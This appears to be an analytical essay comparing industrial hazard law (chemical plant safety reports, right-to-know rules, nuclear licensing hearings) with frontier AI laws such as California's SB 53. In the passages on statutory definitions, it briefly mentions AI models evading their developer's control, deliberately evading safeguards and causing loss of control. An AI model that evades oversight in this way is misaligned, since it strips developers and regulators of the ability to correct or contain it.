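# Global and uninsurable AI harms compared with local industrial accidents

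## Why industrial safety rules assume that harm stays near the site

Chemical plants, nuclear reactors and oil tankers can kill or ruin people who have no part in the business. Lawmakers have long used a fairly stable set of measures to deal with this danger. Operators tell neighbours about the hazard, residents get a hearing, planners keep homes at a distance, governments warn nearby states, and owners carry insurance for the damage they might do. These measures work best when the harm stays within a known area and its cost can be estimated. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them) may cause harm that meets neither condition. At worst, the harm could reach every country at once and cost more than any insurer could pay. How much of industrial safety law carries over to AI depends on how far each measure relies on harm being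 bounded, and on how much AI harm is unbounded.

### Safety plans that operators write themselves

Much of this law starts with a document that the operator writes. The European Union's main law on chemical hazards, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), is known as Seveso III, after an Italian town where a factory released dioxin in 1976. It requires a safety report from every "upper-tier" establishment, the class of site with the largest stocks of dangerous substances. The operator must show that it has a policy for preventing major accidents and a management system to carry it out, that it has identified possible accidents and taken the necessary measures against them, and that its installations are adequately safe and reliable. It must also have internal emergency plans. For the area outside the site, the operator must give the authorities the information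 they need to draw up an external emergency plan and to decide what anyone may build nearby.

The operator reviews the report at least every five years and after any major accident. A public authority examines the report and can forbid the operator to open the site or keep running it.

The American counterpart is the Risk Management Program of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which applies to sites holding more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance. Each site sends the agency a risk management plan. The programme has three tiers of duty, based directly or indirectly on the threat to the community and the environment, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). In that document, the agency proposes to withdraw or relax many duties it added in 2024, including third-party audits and the analysis of safer technologies. In August 2026 the law firm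 Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The proposal does not list any change to the worst-case calculation at the centre of the programme.

### How an operator estimates who could be hurt

That calculation estimates an accident's off-site consequences, meaning the deaths, injuries and damage it causes beyond the site's fence. The regulation, as hosted on the website CustomsMobile, fixes most of the inputs. The operator starts with the largest amount held in any single vessel or pipe. For a toxic gas, the operator assumes that the whole amount escapes at ground level over ten minutes, so a tank holding 40,000 pounds would leak 4,000 pounds a minute. The operator also assumes a wind of only 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, so the cloud disperses slowly.

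A dispersion model then gives the distance the gas travels before it thins to a set concentration, called the endpoint. For an explosion, the endpoint is a blast pressure of one pound per square inch. The operator may count passive protection such as dikes, which work without power or people, if it would survive the accident. Alarms and automatic shut-off systems count only in a second, "alternative" scenario, which has to be more likely than the worst case.

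The distance to the endpoint is the radius of a circle centred on the process. According to EPA's *Does the distance to endpoint start at the process or stationary source*, the choice of worst case ultimately depends on the part beyond the site boundary. The operator then estimates the number of residents inside the circle to two significant digits, using recent census data or a better source, according to EPA's *How must an owner estimate the population when defining off-site impacts?* The operator also notes any schools, hospitals, prisons, parks and large workplaces. With a radius of two miles and 1,000 residents per square mile, the estimate is π × 2² × 1,000, or about 13,000 people. Doubling the radius would quadruple the figure. A real cloud would drift with the wind and not reach all of these people, but the circle includes everyone it could endanger in any wind direction.

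EPA's *Minimum and Maximum Distance to Endpoint* states that no legal limit applies to the radius, though the modelling tool often sets one. The agency's tool, RMP*Comp, has a reporting cut-off at 25 miles. The cut-off is a software convenience, but it suits only hazards that weaken with distance. Gas dilutes, and heat and blast fade, so there is always some distance beyond which the operator can stop counting harm.

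### What the estimate decides

The size of the circle helps determine how much regulation the operator faces. Under the US *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (eCFR, 1994), a process qualifies for the lightest tier only if its worst-case circle stops short of every "public receptor", which includes homes, schools, hospitals, offices and parks outside the site. The process must also have caused no off-site deaths, injuries or clean-up of a protected natural area in the past five years, and the operator must have coordinated its emergency procedures with local responders. An operator with enough empty land around its tanks can therefore avoid most of the programme's duties. In Europe, the estimate feeds into planning, since the safety report informs decisions about new building near the site.

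The estimate also affects who can get information about a site. The eCFR calls the circle a "vulnerable zone", and its *Public Access* rules let anyone check whether an address might lie inside one. In official reading rooms, a person may read the analyses for up to ten sites a month anywhere in the country. Beyond those ten, they may read analyses only for sites in the emergency-planning district where they live or work, and for sites elsewhere whose vulnerable zones extend into that district. Similarly, under Article 14 of Seveso III, *Information to the public*, people likely to be affected by a major accident receive safety instructions without having to ask.

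American operators must hold a public meeting within 90 days of a reportable accident with known off-site effects. To price an operator's liability to third parties, an insurance underwriter needs to know how many people and how much property an accident could reach. The safety report and the risk management plan cover much the same facts, though neither sets a premium.

### Bhopal and Chernobyl

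Bhopal, in central India, is the standard example of a terrible accident whose harm stayed near the site. On the night of 2 to 3 December 1984, a tank at a pesticide plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary released about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, over the crowded neighbourhoods next to it. Several thousand people died, and Indian authorities eventually counted more than half a million injured. The plant had a refrigeration unit, a gas scrubber and a flare tower, but each was either out of use or unable to handle the release. The later American worst-case rule does not take active safeguards like these into account.

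A map of the city could show who had been in danger at Bhopal, and both the victims and the owner of the gas could be identified. Even so, nobody paid for the harm in full. India sought about $3.3 billion, Union Carbide settled in 1989 for $470 million, and survivors have disputed the sum ever since.

The Chernobyl accident caused harm far from its site. A reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the outside world learned of it two days later, when workers at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away set off radiation alarms. Soviet authorities cleared a zone of 30 kilometres around the plant, but wind and rain left heavy patches of fallout far beyond it. Some Welsh sheep farms remained under restrictions until 2012. Industrial accidents can therefore cause harm across borders, and it would be too simple to call factory harms local and AI harms global. Still,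 Chernobyl had one source, which workers could eventually cover, and its fallout thinned as it spread and decayed over time, whereas people can copy an AI model, and its output does not weaken with distance.

### How the law defines an AI catastrophe

AI companies also write their own plans for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their models, called frontier safety frameworks. Leading developers began to publish these voluntarily in 2023, and California made them compulsory for the largest firms with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have yearly revenues above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow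 a framework, and review it every year.

The plan required by California's SB 53 resembles a safety report, but it doesn't map the area that an accident could affect. The regulator sets the wind speed, release time and endpoint that a chemical operator must use, while an AI developer describes its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Firms take on heavier duties based on computing power and revenue, not the number of people who could be harmed. SB 53 also gives no authority the power to approve the plan before a model's release or to keep the model off the market, whereas a Seveso authority can keep a plant shut. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the act caps the penalty for a major incident at $1 million.

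SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will play a material part in one of two outcomes: either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property losses and damage exceed $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things in it:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
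- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

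Neither definition depends on where the harm occurs. Fifty-one deaths in one hospital would count the same under California's definition as fifty-one deaths in fifty-one countries. The phrase "single incident" comes closest to setting a boundary, but it only requires the harms to share a cause. The thresholds are also lower than the word "catastrophic" might suggest. Bhopal killed many times more people than California's threshold requires, and large industrial firms already buy insurance against billion-dollar losses. An event can therefore be catastrophic under these statutes and still be local, insurable, or both.

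### Reach and cost

Discussions of AI risk often confuse how far a harm spreads with whether anyone (the operator, its insurers, an industry pool) can bear the cost. Four examples show that the first does not determine the second.

| Example | How far the harm spreads | Who could bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tank explosion at a chemical plant | The streets around the site | Usually the operator and its insurers |
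| Severe reactor accident | From one region to a continent | The operator in part, the state for much of the rest |
| Chatbot's defamatory answer | Readers anywhere, but one identifiable victim | The developer or its insurer |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Worldwide | No company or private insurer |

Safety rules that draw a circle around a site were designed for accidents like a tank explosion. A reactor accident is harder to classify because how far the harm spreads varies more than the accident's capacity to bankrupt the operator. Most of the damage from the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns fell within Japan, but the official cost estimate passed 20 trillion yen and the operator needed state support to survive.

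A chatbot's false statement that someone took bribes can appear on a screen in any country, so a safety distance would not help. But the victim can be identified, a court can put a figure on the injury, and a large company can pay it. However, many customers rely on the same few models, so a single defect could lead to many modest claims that add up to one very large loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of deployments that depend on just three providers at over 80 per cent.

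In an AI-assisted pandemic, the pathogen would multiply as it spread from person to person, whereas a gas cloud thins out as it travels, and there would be no endpoint beyond which to stop counting the harm. Covid-19 killed millions of people and cost the world economy trillions of dollars. Private insurance cannot cover societal-scale losses like these, which are often hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

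There is disagreement about how much AI harm is uninsurable. Trout and colleagues, a group drawn from insurers, universities and AI companies, think that policies covering AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) could have limits in the billions by 2030. But they think weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI need purpose-built institutions. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers can handle much less. They expect insurers to cope with crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent enough to yield data, but to struggle with many everyday failures of chatbots and agents.

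## What neighbours of a plant are told and what the public is told about AI

Telling people about a hazard costs much less than insuring it, and an operator can warn them without knowing what an accident would cost. But a warning is useful only if the people who receive it can act on it. Right-to-know laws create a legal duty to tell the public, especially neighbours, about hazards at a site. They are based on the assumption that the people who need the information live nearby, where they can get out of the way or put pressure on the operator.

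### How information gets from the plant to the resident

The US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, after the Bhopal disaster and after a leak at a sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, injured 134 people. According to EPA's *Guide to the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act* (2025), once a plant holds more than a threshold amount of an "extremely hazardous substance" (between 1 and 10,000 pounds, depending on the substance), it has 60 days to notify the authorities and name a coordinator to work with the local emergency planning committee. The committee includes local officials, responders, community groups, the media and the facilities themselves. It writes the accident plan, which covers evacuation routes and a method for working out whom a leak would reach.

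By 1 March each year the plant also sends the committee, a state commission and the fire department an inventory of its hazardous chemicals, with approximate amounts and storage places. Residents can ask to see it. The plant may withhold a chemical's location from them, and may claim the chemical's exact identity as a trade secret.

If a reportable amount escapes, the plant must notify the committee and the state at once, usually by telephone. The caller names the chemical and gives the quantity, any known health risks and the right precautions, such as evacuating or staying indoors. Trade secrecy does not apply to these notices. The plant then files a written report, which state and local bodies must make public, according to EPA. Since 2018, drinking-water utilities have also received the notice if the release affects their source.

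The act's best-known product is the Toxics Release Inventory, a free public database. Every July, factories in covered industries report how much they released or handled as waste in the previous year, for each of about 800 chemicals. These reports mostly cover routine pollution, so evidence about the inventory's effects applies only indirectly to accidents.

Much of this depends on the local committee, which may be inactive. A 2023 survey that EPA cites counted 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status, roughly a third of the total.

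European law depends less on residents asking for information. The European Union requires every Seveso site to explain in simple terms what it does, which dangerous substances it holds, how the public will be warned and how people should respond. Upper-tier sites must also summarise the main accident scenarios and control measures. People at risk receive safety instructions without asking. *Information to the public* also lets anyone request the safety report, though the authorities can release an edited version. A European Union (2014) questionnaire asks each government whether safety information went out for every upper-tier site in the past five years, and whether it went by leaflet, email or text message.

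### Protecting oneself and pressing the operator

Some of this information helps people protect themselves. A family that knows what a siren means can close the windows, and a firefighter who knows what is burning can put on a mask. In 2024 a fire at the BioLab chemical facility in Rockdale County, Georgia, sent hazardous smoke over the area. Two sheriff's deputies approached it without respiratory protection and, their lawyer says, without knowing what was in the smoke. The Atlanta Focal's *EPA Proposal Could Weaken Chemical Safety Transparency Two Years After BioLab Fire* (2026) reports that, according to the lawyer, the deputies have lost 40 to 50 per cent of their lung function. Federal investigators found that the site held nearly twice as much reactive material as it had reported to the county, and that the federal risk-management rules did not cover those chemicals.

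Other information lets people press the operator to become safer. Neighbours can complain, investors can sell their shares and officials can tighten permits. People don't have to be near the plant to apply this pressure, so this kind of information looks more promising for AI. Economists have studied the Toxics Release Inventory for three decades to find out whether such pressure works.

### Did the Toxics Release Inventory reduce pollution?

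Reported releases fell by more than 45 per cent between 1988 and 1994, although the inventory did not require firms to cut them. Early research suggested that investors caused the fall. A 1995 study by James Hamilton found that share prices dropped when firms disclosed their releases. Two years later, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the firms with the largest drops in share price later reported the largest cuts in releases. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a review of the evidence in the *California Law Review*, describes how these findings persuaded many legal scholars that disclosure could take the place of regulation.

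Firms report their own figures, and they can change the figures without changing the pollution. Some moved waste off-site. Others may have dropped below the reporting threshold, which depends on how much of a chemical a factory uses, not how much it releases. A factory that cuts its use of a solvent from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 can disappear from the data while polluting almost as much as before. Using Massachusetts data, Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that up to 40 per cent of the state's reported decline could have come from facilities that no longer had to report. When she divided facilities into quarters by performance, ignoring the threshold put them in the wrong quarter up to 45 per cent of the time.

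In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui (2005) studied oil refineries, which can't easily switch to unlisted chemicals. She linked each refinery's reported releases to census data on its inputs, output and spending on pollution control. The refineries had become substantially cleaner, and not because they had substituted chemicals or changed products. But toxic releases fell where refineries spent more on controlling ordinary air pollutants, which conventional regulation already limited. They were also lower in states with their own targets for toxic pollution. Bui concluded that the clean-up was largely a by-product of conventional regulation, and that disclosure probably worked mainly through state and local governments that used the data.

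She also found a flaw in the share-price studies. The government publishes every firm's data on the same day, so any other news that day moves many of the shares together. Earlier researchers had treated the price movements as independent, which can make a chance result look significant. After she corrected for this, the effect for oil companies was no longer significant.

Two further studies used expansions of the inventory. Bennear compared newly listed chemicals with ones the same facility already had to report. If disclosure drives reductions, releases of the newly listed chemicals should have fallen faster, but the difference was usually not statistically significant. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that after an expansion of the list, smaller establishments, privately owned ones and those close to their headquarters improved faster, so an average close to zero may hide real changes at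 some plants.

Evidence on whether neighbours noticed is mixed. *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, a study of Massachusetts, found no significant effect of the data on house prices, and ruled out a rise of more than 0.5 per cent even after large declines in releases. But *Toxic Assets* (2012) found that median prices fell by 2 to 3 per cent in affected areas when power plants and other heavy polluters joined the inventory in 1998. Perhaps buyers react to a large surprise but ignore an annual update.

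*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* concludes that the inventory neither changed firms' behaviour nor informed the public. That seems slightly too strong given Bui's evidence that state governments used it. But her evidence fits the review's more general finding that disclosure works best when it gives someone a legal means of influencing firms, and that pressure from consumers and investors achieves much less.

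### Worst-case data and the fear of terrorism

A map of where a leak would kill the most people is useful to both residents and attackers. In the late 1990s, the EPA was due to receive worst-case analyses from thousands of sites, and security officials were alarmed that these might be put in a searchable online database. Congress responded with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). It barred officials, their contractors and approved researchers from giving the analyses to the public except through authorised channels, with fines of up to $1 million a year for wilful violations. Operators could still publish their own analyses.

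The act also ordered the government to assess the dangers and benefits of openness. According to EPA's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000), a summary issued with the Justice Department, public access would give operators a reason to reduce accident risk, while an internet database would raise the risk of deliberate releases. The compromise was a system of reading rooms and address checks that still exists. Visitors to the reading rooms show photo identification and may take handwritten notes but not make copies.

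EPA has changed its position several times on public access to the less sensitive parts of the risk management plan. In 2017 it let anyone request chemical hazard information from an operator, who had 45 days to reply. It withdrew that right in 2019 on security grounds. In 2024 it restored the right for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a site. It chose six miles because 90 per cent of worst-case distances for toxic gases fall within that range. In February 2026 EPA proposed ending these requests and putting basic information on a website, including substance names and accident histories. The site would have no map, and users could search only by county or facility name, so a resident near a county line would have to know to search the next county too. This was still a proposal in mid-November 2026, according to The Atlanta Focal.

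There is little evidence for restricting sensitive plan information on security grounds. EPA says it knows of no new data linking the release of such information to more crime, and a database of attacks on chemical sites lists no terrorist event at a North American processing plant since the 1970s. But access to the worst-case analyses has been restricted since 1999, so this evidence cannot show that full publication would have been safe.

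Chemical law can limit the risk of disclosing hazardous information by giving the fullest access to people near the site, who have the most to gain from it. If an AI developer's test results showed how a model could help someone make a pathogen, no local group would have a stronger claim than anyone else to see them.

### What AI developers must disclose

Three sets of rules require disclosure from frontier AI developers. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act.

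| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public receives | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Information on safety protocols | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Officials also receive | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
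| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California, a developer must publish changes to its frontier safety framework within 30 days and must not lie about catastrophic risks or how it handles them, as AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a transparency report covering the model's capabilities, its intended uses and the restrictions on them, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*. The largest developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe outsiders' role, and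 they can include all of this in the model card they already publish, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they explain the redaction as far as they safely can.

Some of the most useful information goes only to officials. Every three months, large developers send California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which the public may know nothing about. The office also receives reports of "critical safety incidents". Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists model tampering that causes serious harm, loss of control that leads to injury, and a model's deliberate evasion of its developer's safeguards. The California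 Legislature's *SB 53* exempts the reports from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated account of incidents each year.

The European rules give a signatory two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

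### Who can act on these disclosures?

For ordinary harms, a transparency report can work somewhat like a Seveso leaflet. A hospital that reads that a developer does not intend its model for diagnosis can avoid using it for that. A bank can compare two developers' reports and buy from the more careful developer, although the comparison is hard because each developer sets its own risk thresholds.

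People can't use disclosure to avoid the catastrophic risks that SB 53 is mainly about. A resident of Lagos or Leeds who reads that a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon can't move out of range, and refusing to use the model doesn't protect them from someone else who does. Readers can still use a published framework to press the developer, but if the Toxics Release Inventory is any guide, pressure from customers and investors will not achieve much by itself.

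Legal enforcement is more promising. A large developer in California must follow the framework it publishes, so a journalist or researcher who finds a broken promise can give the attorney general evidence for a case. Publication can therefore have some effect even if few members of the public read the framework. Developers can weaken that effect by promising little, and the maximum penalty is small for companies of their size.

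Incident reports could help people protect themselves if the reports reached the right people in time. California's Office of Emergency Services and its attorney general may pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The California Legislature asks for the date, a short plain statement of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A chemical plant, by contrast, must give advice on precautions in its first call, and its report becomes public.

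SB 53 also has no equivalent of the rule that the affected water company must be notified of a spill. Suppose a developer discovers that its model has found a way into common hospital software. The hospitals could install a fix or disconnect the system, but the act does not require anyone to tell them. Lawmakers could add a duty to notify them fairly easily, because it would require knowing who is exposed, not where they live. Such a duty would help less in a pandemic, where everyone is exposed and most people can do little until public-health authorities act.

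### Substitutes for a neighbourhood

No local committee watches over an AI model, so other people have to do that work. Volunteers already collect press reports of harms in the AI Incident Database, a public archive that opened in 2020. It gives regulators and researchers examples to learn from, but only of harms that someone noticed and published. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the law does not require companies to report many kinds of AI incident, and that the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI. They favour compulsory reporting partly because it would give insurers and governments data they lack. Bennear's findings suggest that a fall in reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because companies may have become safer or may have decided that fewer events meet the definition.

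AI company employees can see things outsiders can't, including unreleased models. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who handle critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections are more like a plant worker's than a neighbour's. They do not cover disclosures to the press, and they help only if whoever receives the report has the skill and authority to act on it.

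Independent evaluators can examine dangerous details that a developer should not publish. Chemical law set a precedent in 1999, when Congress told the EPA to give worst-case data to qualified researchers, including those from public-interest groups, and barred them from passing it on. Access depended on what people could do with the information, wherever they lived. Under the EU Code, signatories should bring in independent external evaluators for their riskiest AI models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator can be found. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use third parties but does not require them to use any. In either case the public has to trust a summary, so it matters who chooses the evaluators and whether the evaluators can publish their disagreements.

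### A prospectus for the public

Anthropic plans to sell shares on the stock market, which requires a prospectus telling investors what could go wrong. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, calculates that risks fill about 30 per cent of the company's filing. The filing treats catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents as possible harms to Anthropic. Chakravorti proposes a companion "Public Risk Statement" on the harms to everyone else. It would state, for example, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

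Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, bases the idea on a register of AI harms that he built with Oxfam. Its 103 entries record who bore the harm and whether a remedy is ready. He also sees a basis for the statement in company law, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and Delaware requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects.

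The register may be more useful than the statement. Chakravorti's examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on AI, and a Kenyan worker who labelled traumatic material. Anthropic did not make the Dutch system, and the Kenyan labelling was for OpenAI. A register of the whole industry can include such cases, which one company's statement about its own products would leave out.

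The larger problem is that readers could do little with a Public Risk Statement. An investor who dislikes a prospectus can decline to buy, and one who relied on a false prospectus can sue, but members of the public can't decline their share of a catastrophic risk. Delaware's benefit report goes to shareholders, and only those with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the company's duty to balance profit against the public interest. The statement would therefore need a regulator who could demand corrections, or a right for affected people to challenge it.

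## Public hearings and the right to contest a decision

Disclosure informs people about a hazard but gives them no say in whether a company may create it. Nuclear law lets some people and groups, called intervenors, become parties to a reactor's licensing case in order to contest it. They can challenge the operator's safety case before a panel of judges, which can rule against the licence. The right to intervene depends largely on living near the reactor, so it would be hard to apply to an AI model that could affect people anywhere.

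### Contesting a reactor licence

Section 189a of the US Atomic Energy Act, as reproduced on the legal website Counsel Stack, requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to grant a hearing to "any person whose interest may be affected". The process starts when the NRC accepts an application for review and publishes a notice in the Federal Register. In the most complex cases, opponents then have 60 days to file a petition.

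The petition must show standing, meaning a personal stake in the outcome. It must also make at least one admissible "contention", a specific claim that the application falls short of a legal requirement, so a general claim that the reactor is dangerous would fail. For example, a contention that the flood analysis omits an upstream dam might be admitted if the petitioner cites the relevant part of the application, supports the claim with facts or expert opinion, and shows that it matters to the licensing decision.

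A licensing board, usually one lawyer and two technical experts, rules on the petition. If the board admits a contention, the parties file written testimony and the board does most of the questioning. The applicant has the burden of proof. According to the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the board's decision takes effect immediately by default, so a reactor can receive its licence while an appeal continues. The losing side can ask the commissioners who head the NRC to review the decision, and can then go to a federal appeals court.

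The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects about 15 proceedings a year to attract hearing requests, according to Gayed's *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (2026). It expects to grant requests in about 60 per cent of them, and only about a third to reach an evidentiary hearing.

### How distance becomes a right to be heard

The NRC borrows its test for standing from the federal courts. A petitioner must normally show that they face a concrete injury, that the licensed activity would cause it, and that a favourable ruling would prevent it. Someone worried about a meltdown would struggle to show that they face such an injury, because the hearing is often supposed to settle how likely an accident is.

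For new reactors, the NRC avoids this problem by presuming that people who live or often spend time within about 50 miles of one have standing, because a large release of radioactive material could plausibly reach them. Someone who lives 70 miles away has to explain how the harm would reach them, rather than just give an address.

The presumption of standing weakens when the hazard is small. In 1998 a citizens' group opposed a licence amendment about a new sump pump system at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, and the licensing board found that the group lacked standing. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* in the case refers to an "obvious potential for offsite consequences" or some other plausible risk of injury.

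Sharing a risk with many others does not weaken a person's claim. The presumption requires only a boundary with some people outside it, and it covered all of the more than 17 million people who lived within 50 miles of the Indian Point plant, north of New York City.

### What hearings changed at Shoreham and Sizewell

In the 1960s, the Long Island Lighting Company planned a reactor at Shoreham, east of New York City, at an estimated cost of less than $100 million. Opponents fought it in licensing hearings for years. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in emergency planning for Shoreham, and New York State backed the county.

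The NRC granted Shoreham a full-power licence anyway in April 1989. By then the company had agreed to sell the finished plant to the state for $1 so the state could dismantle it. The plant had cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially. The hearings gave opponents time and a place to present evidence, but the opponents won because the plant needed local government's cooperation.

Britain held a public inquiry into its Sizewell B nuclear reactor, in which an inspector heard evidence and advised ministers. The inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, sat for 340 days between 1983 and 1985 and recommended approval, which the government gave in 1987. The objectors lost, but Layfield also recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. It did so in 1988, and the document influenced British safety regulation well beyond nuclear power. AI developers choose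 their own risk thresholds without a comparable public examination.

### Delay, cost and unequal resources

Critics of hearings mainly complain about delay. According to a 2013 NRC memo, the agency had very general standards for standing and contentions before Three Mile Island and re-examined them because hearings grew longer after the accident. The NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) argued that the agency's procedures prolonged cases without improving decisions, and made most hearings less formal.

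It is hard to tell how much delay the hearings themselves cause. Shoreham also suffered from design changes, construction problems and high interest rates. The direct costs are easier to estimate. Gayed reports from NRC figures that applicants, petitioners and the agency together spend $59.9 million a year on contested cases, or about $4 million for each proceeding that attracts a hearing request.

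Intervenors have much less money than applicants, and many can't afford a lawyer. Congress forbids the NRC to pay intervenors' expenses. In March 2026 the NRC complained that non-lawyers often misunderstood its procedures and made arguments it could not consider, which also shows how difficult the process is for ordinary residents. The agency proposed requiring groups and local governments to appear through lawyers. According to Gayed, the final rule still lets non-lawyers represent themselves.

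Ontario tried to reduce this imbalance. Under its Intervenor Funding Project Act, which took effect in 1989, a panel could order the company seeking approval to pay opponents' costs in advance. The opponents had to represent a clear interest that mattered to the public and show that hearing from them separately would help the board. They also had to lack the money themselves and have tried to raise it elsewhere.

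The largest test was the hearing on a 25-year plan by the utility Ontario Hydro, which included new nuclear reactors. Intervenors received roughly C$20 million in awards. Ontario Hydro withdrew the plan in 1993, after its forecasts of electricity demand proved too high, so it is unknown whether the funded experts would have changed the board's decision. A 1992 evaluation by the law professors W. A. Bogart and Marcia Valiante was broadly favourable, but the province let the act lapse in 1996.

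### Faster hearings since 2024

The United States has since prioritized faster reactor licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires the NRC to finish hearings within two years of accepting an application for certain reactors that use approved designs at existing sites. Executive Order 14300, which President Donald Trump signed in May 2025, requires a final decision within 18 months on an application for any new reactor and within a year on an application to keep an existing one running.

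The NRC adopted new hearing rules in October 2026, and they apply to hearing notices from 3 December. They sort cases into three tracks, as Gayed describes:

| Track | Typical case | Time to request a hearing | Target for completion after the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | New reactor without an approved design | 60 days | 262 days |
| Focused | Most licence renewals | 45 days | 217 days |
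| Expedited | Some small increases in a reactor's power | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

Hearings used to start only after NRC staff finished their technical review. They will now start as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). An intervenor may therefore have to argue its case before it can read the staff's conclusions. The new rules do not change who has standing, and the NRC dropped a proposal that would have required petitioners to present more of their evidence at the start.

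The agency is also changing when it holds the hearings that are required for new reactors even if nobody objects. These hearings used to follow the staff review and confirm that it was adequate (ExchangeMonitor, *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner*, 2026), but a 2026 policy moves them near the start of the process. The law firm Morgan Lewis says the policy emphasises early public participation (*NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing*, 2026). The public can raise concerns sooner, but will not yet have a finished review to question.

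### Who would have standing against an AI model?

Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act provides for a public hearing before a developer releases a model. If a legislature created one by copying section 189a, a 50-mile rule would be no use for deciding who could take part, because a harm such as an AI-assisted pandemic would be worldwide. The legislature would have to admit everyone or choose participants some other way.

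European courts have faced a similar problem with climate change. Families from several countries challenged the EU's emissions targets in 2018, and the EU's Court of Justice refused to hear their case in 2021. Under EU law, the families could bring the case only if the targets affected each of them individually, in a way that set them apart from other people. The court held that climate change did not meet this test merely because it affected each person differently. This approach makes a claim harder to bring as the harm spreads more widely.

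A legislature could write a more generous rule. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental decisions, treats qualifying environmental groups as having a sufficient interest to challenge permits for hazardous sites, wherever their members live. A similar rule could let groups with a record of work on AI safety bring challenges. In the United States, an agency could hear such a group, but if the group lost there, it would still have to show a concrete injury to appeal in federal court.

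Giving officials discretion to admit useful outsiders probably wouldn't be enough. The NRC has allowed boards to admit intervenors who lack standing, but it found only two cases since 2004 in which a board did so. The commissioners overturned one of those decisions, and in the other the intervenor had standing anyway. In March 2026 the NRC proposed abolishing the option.

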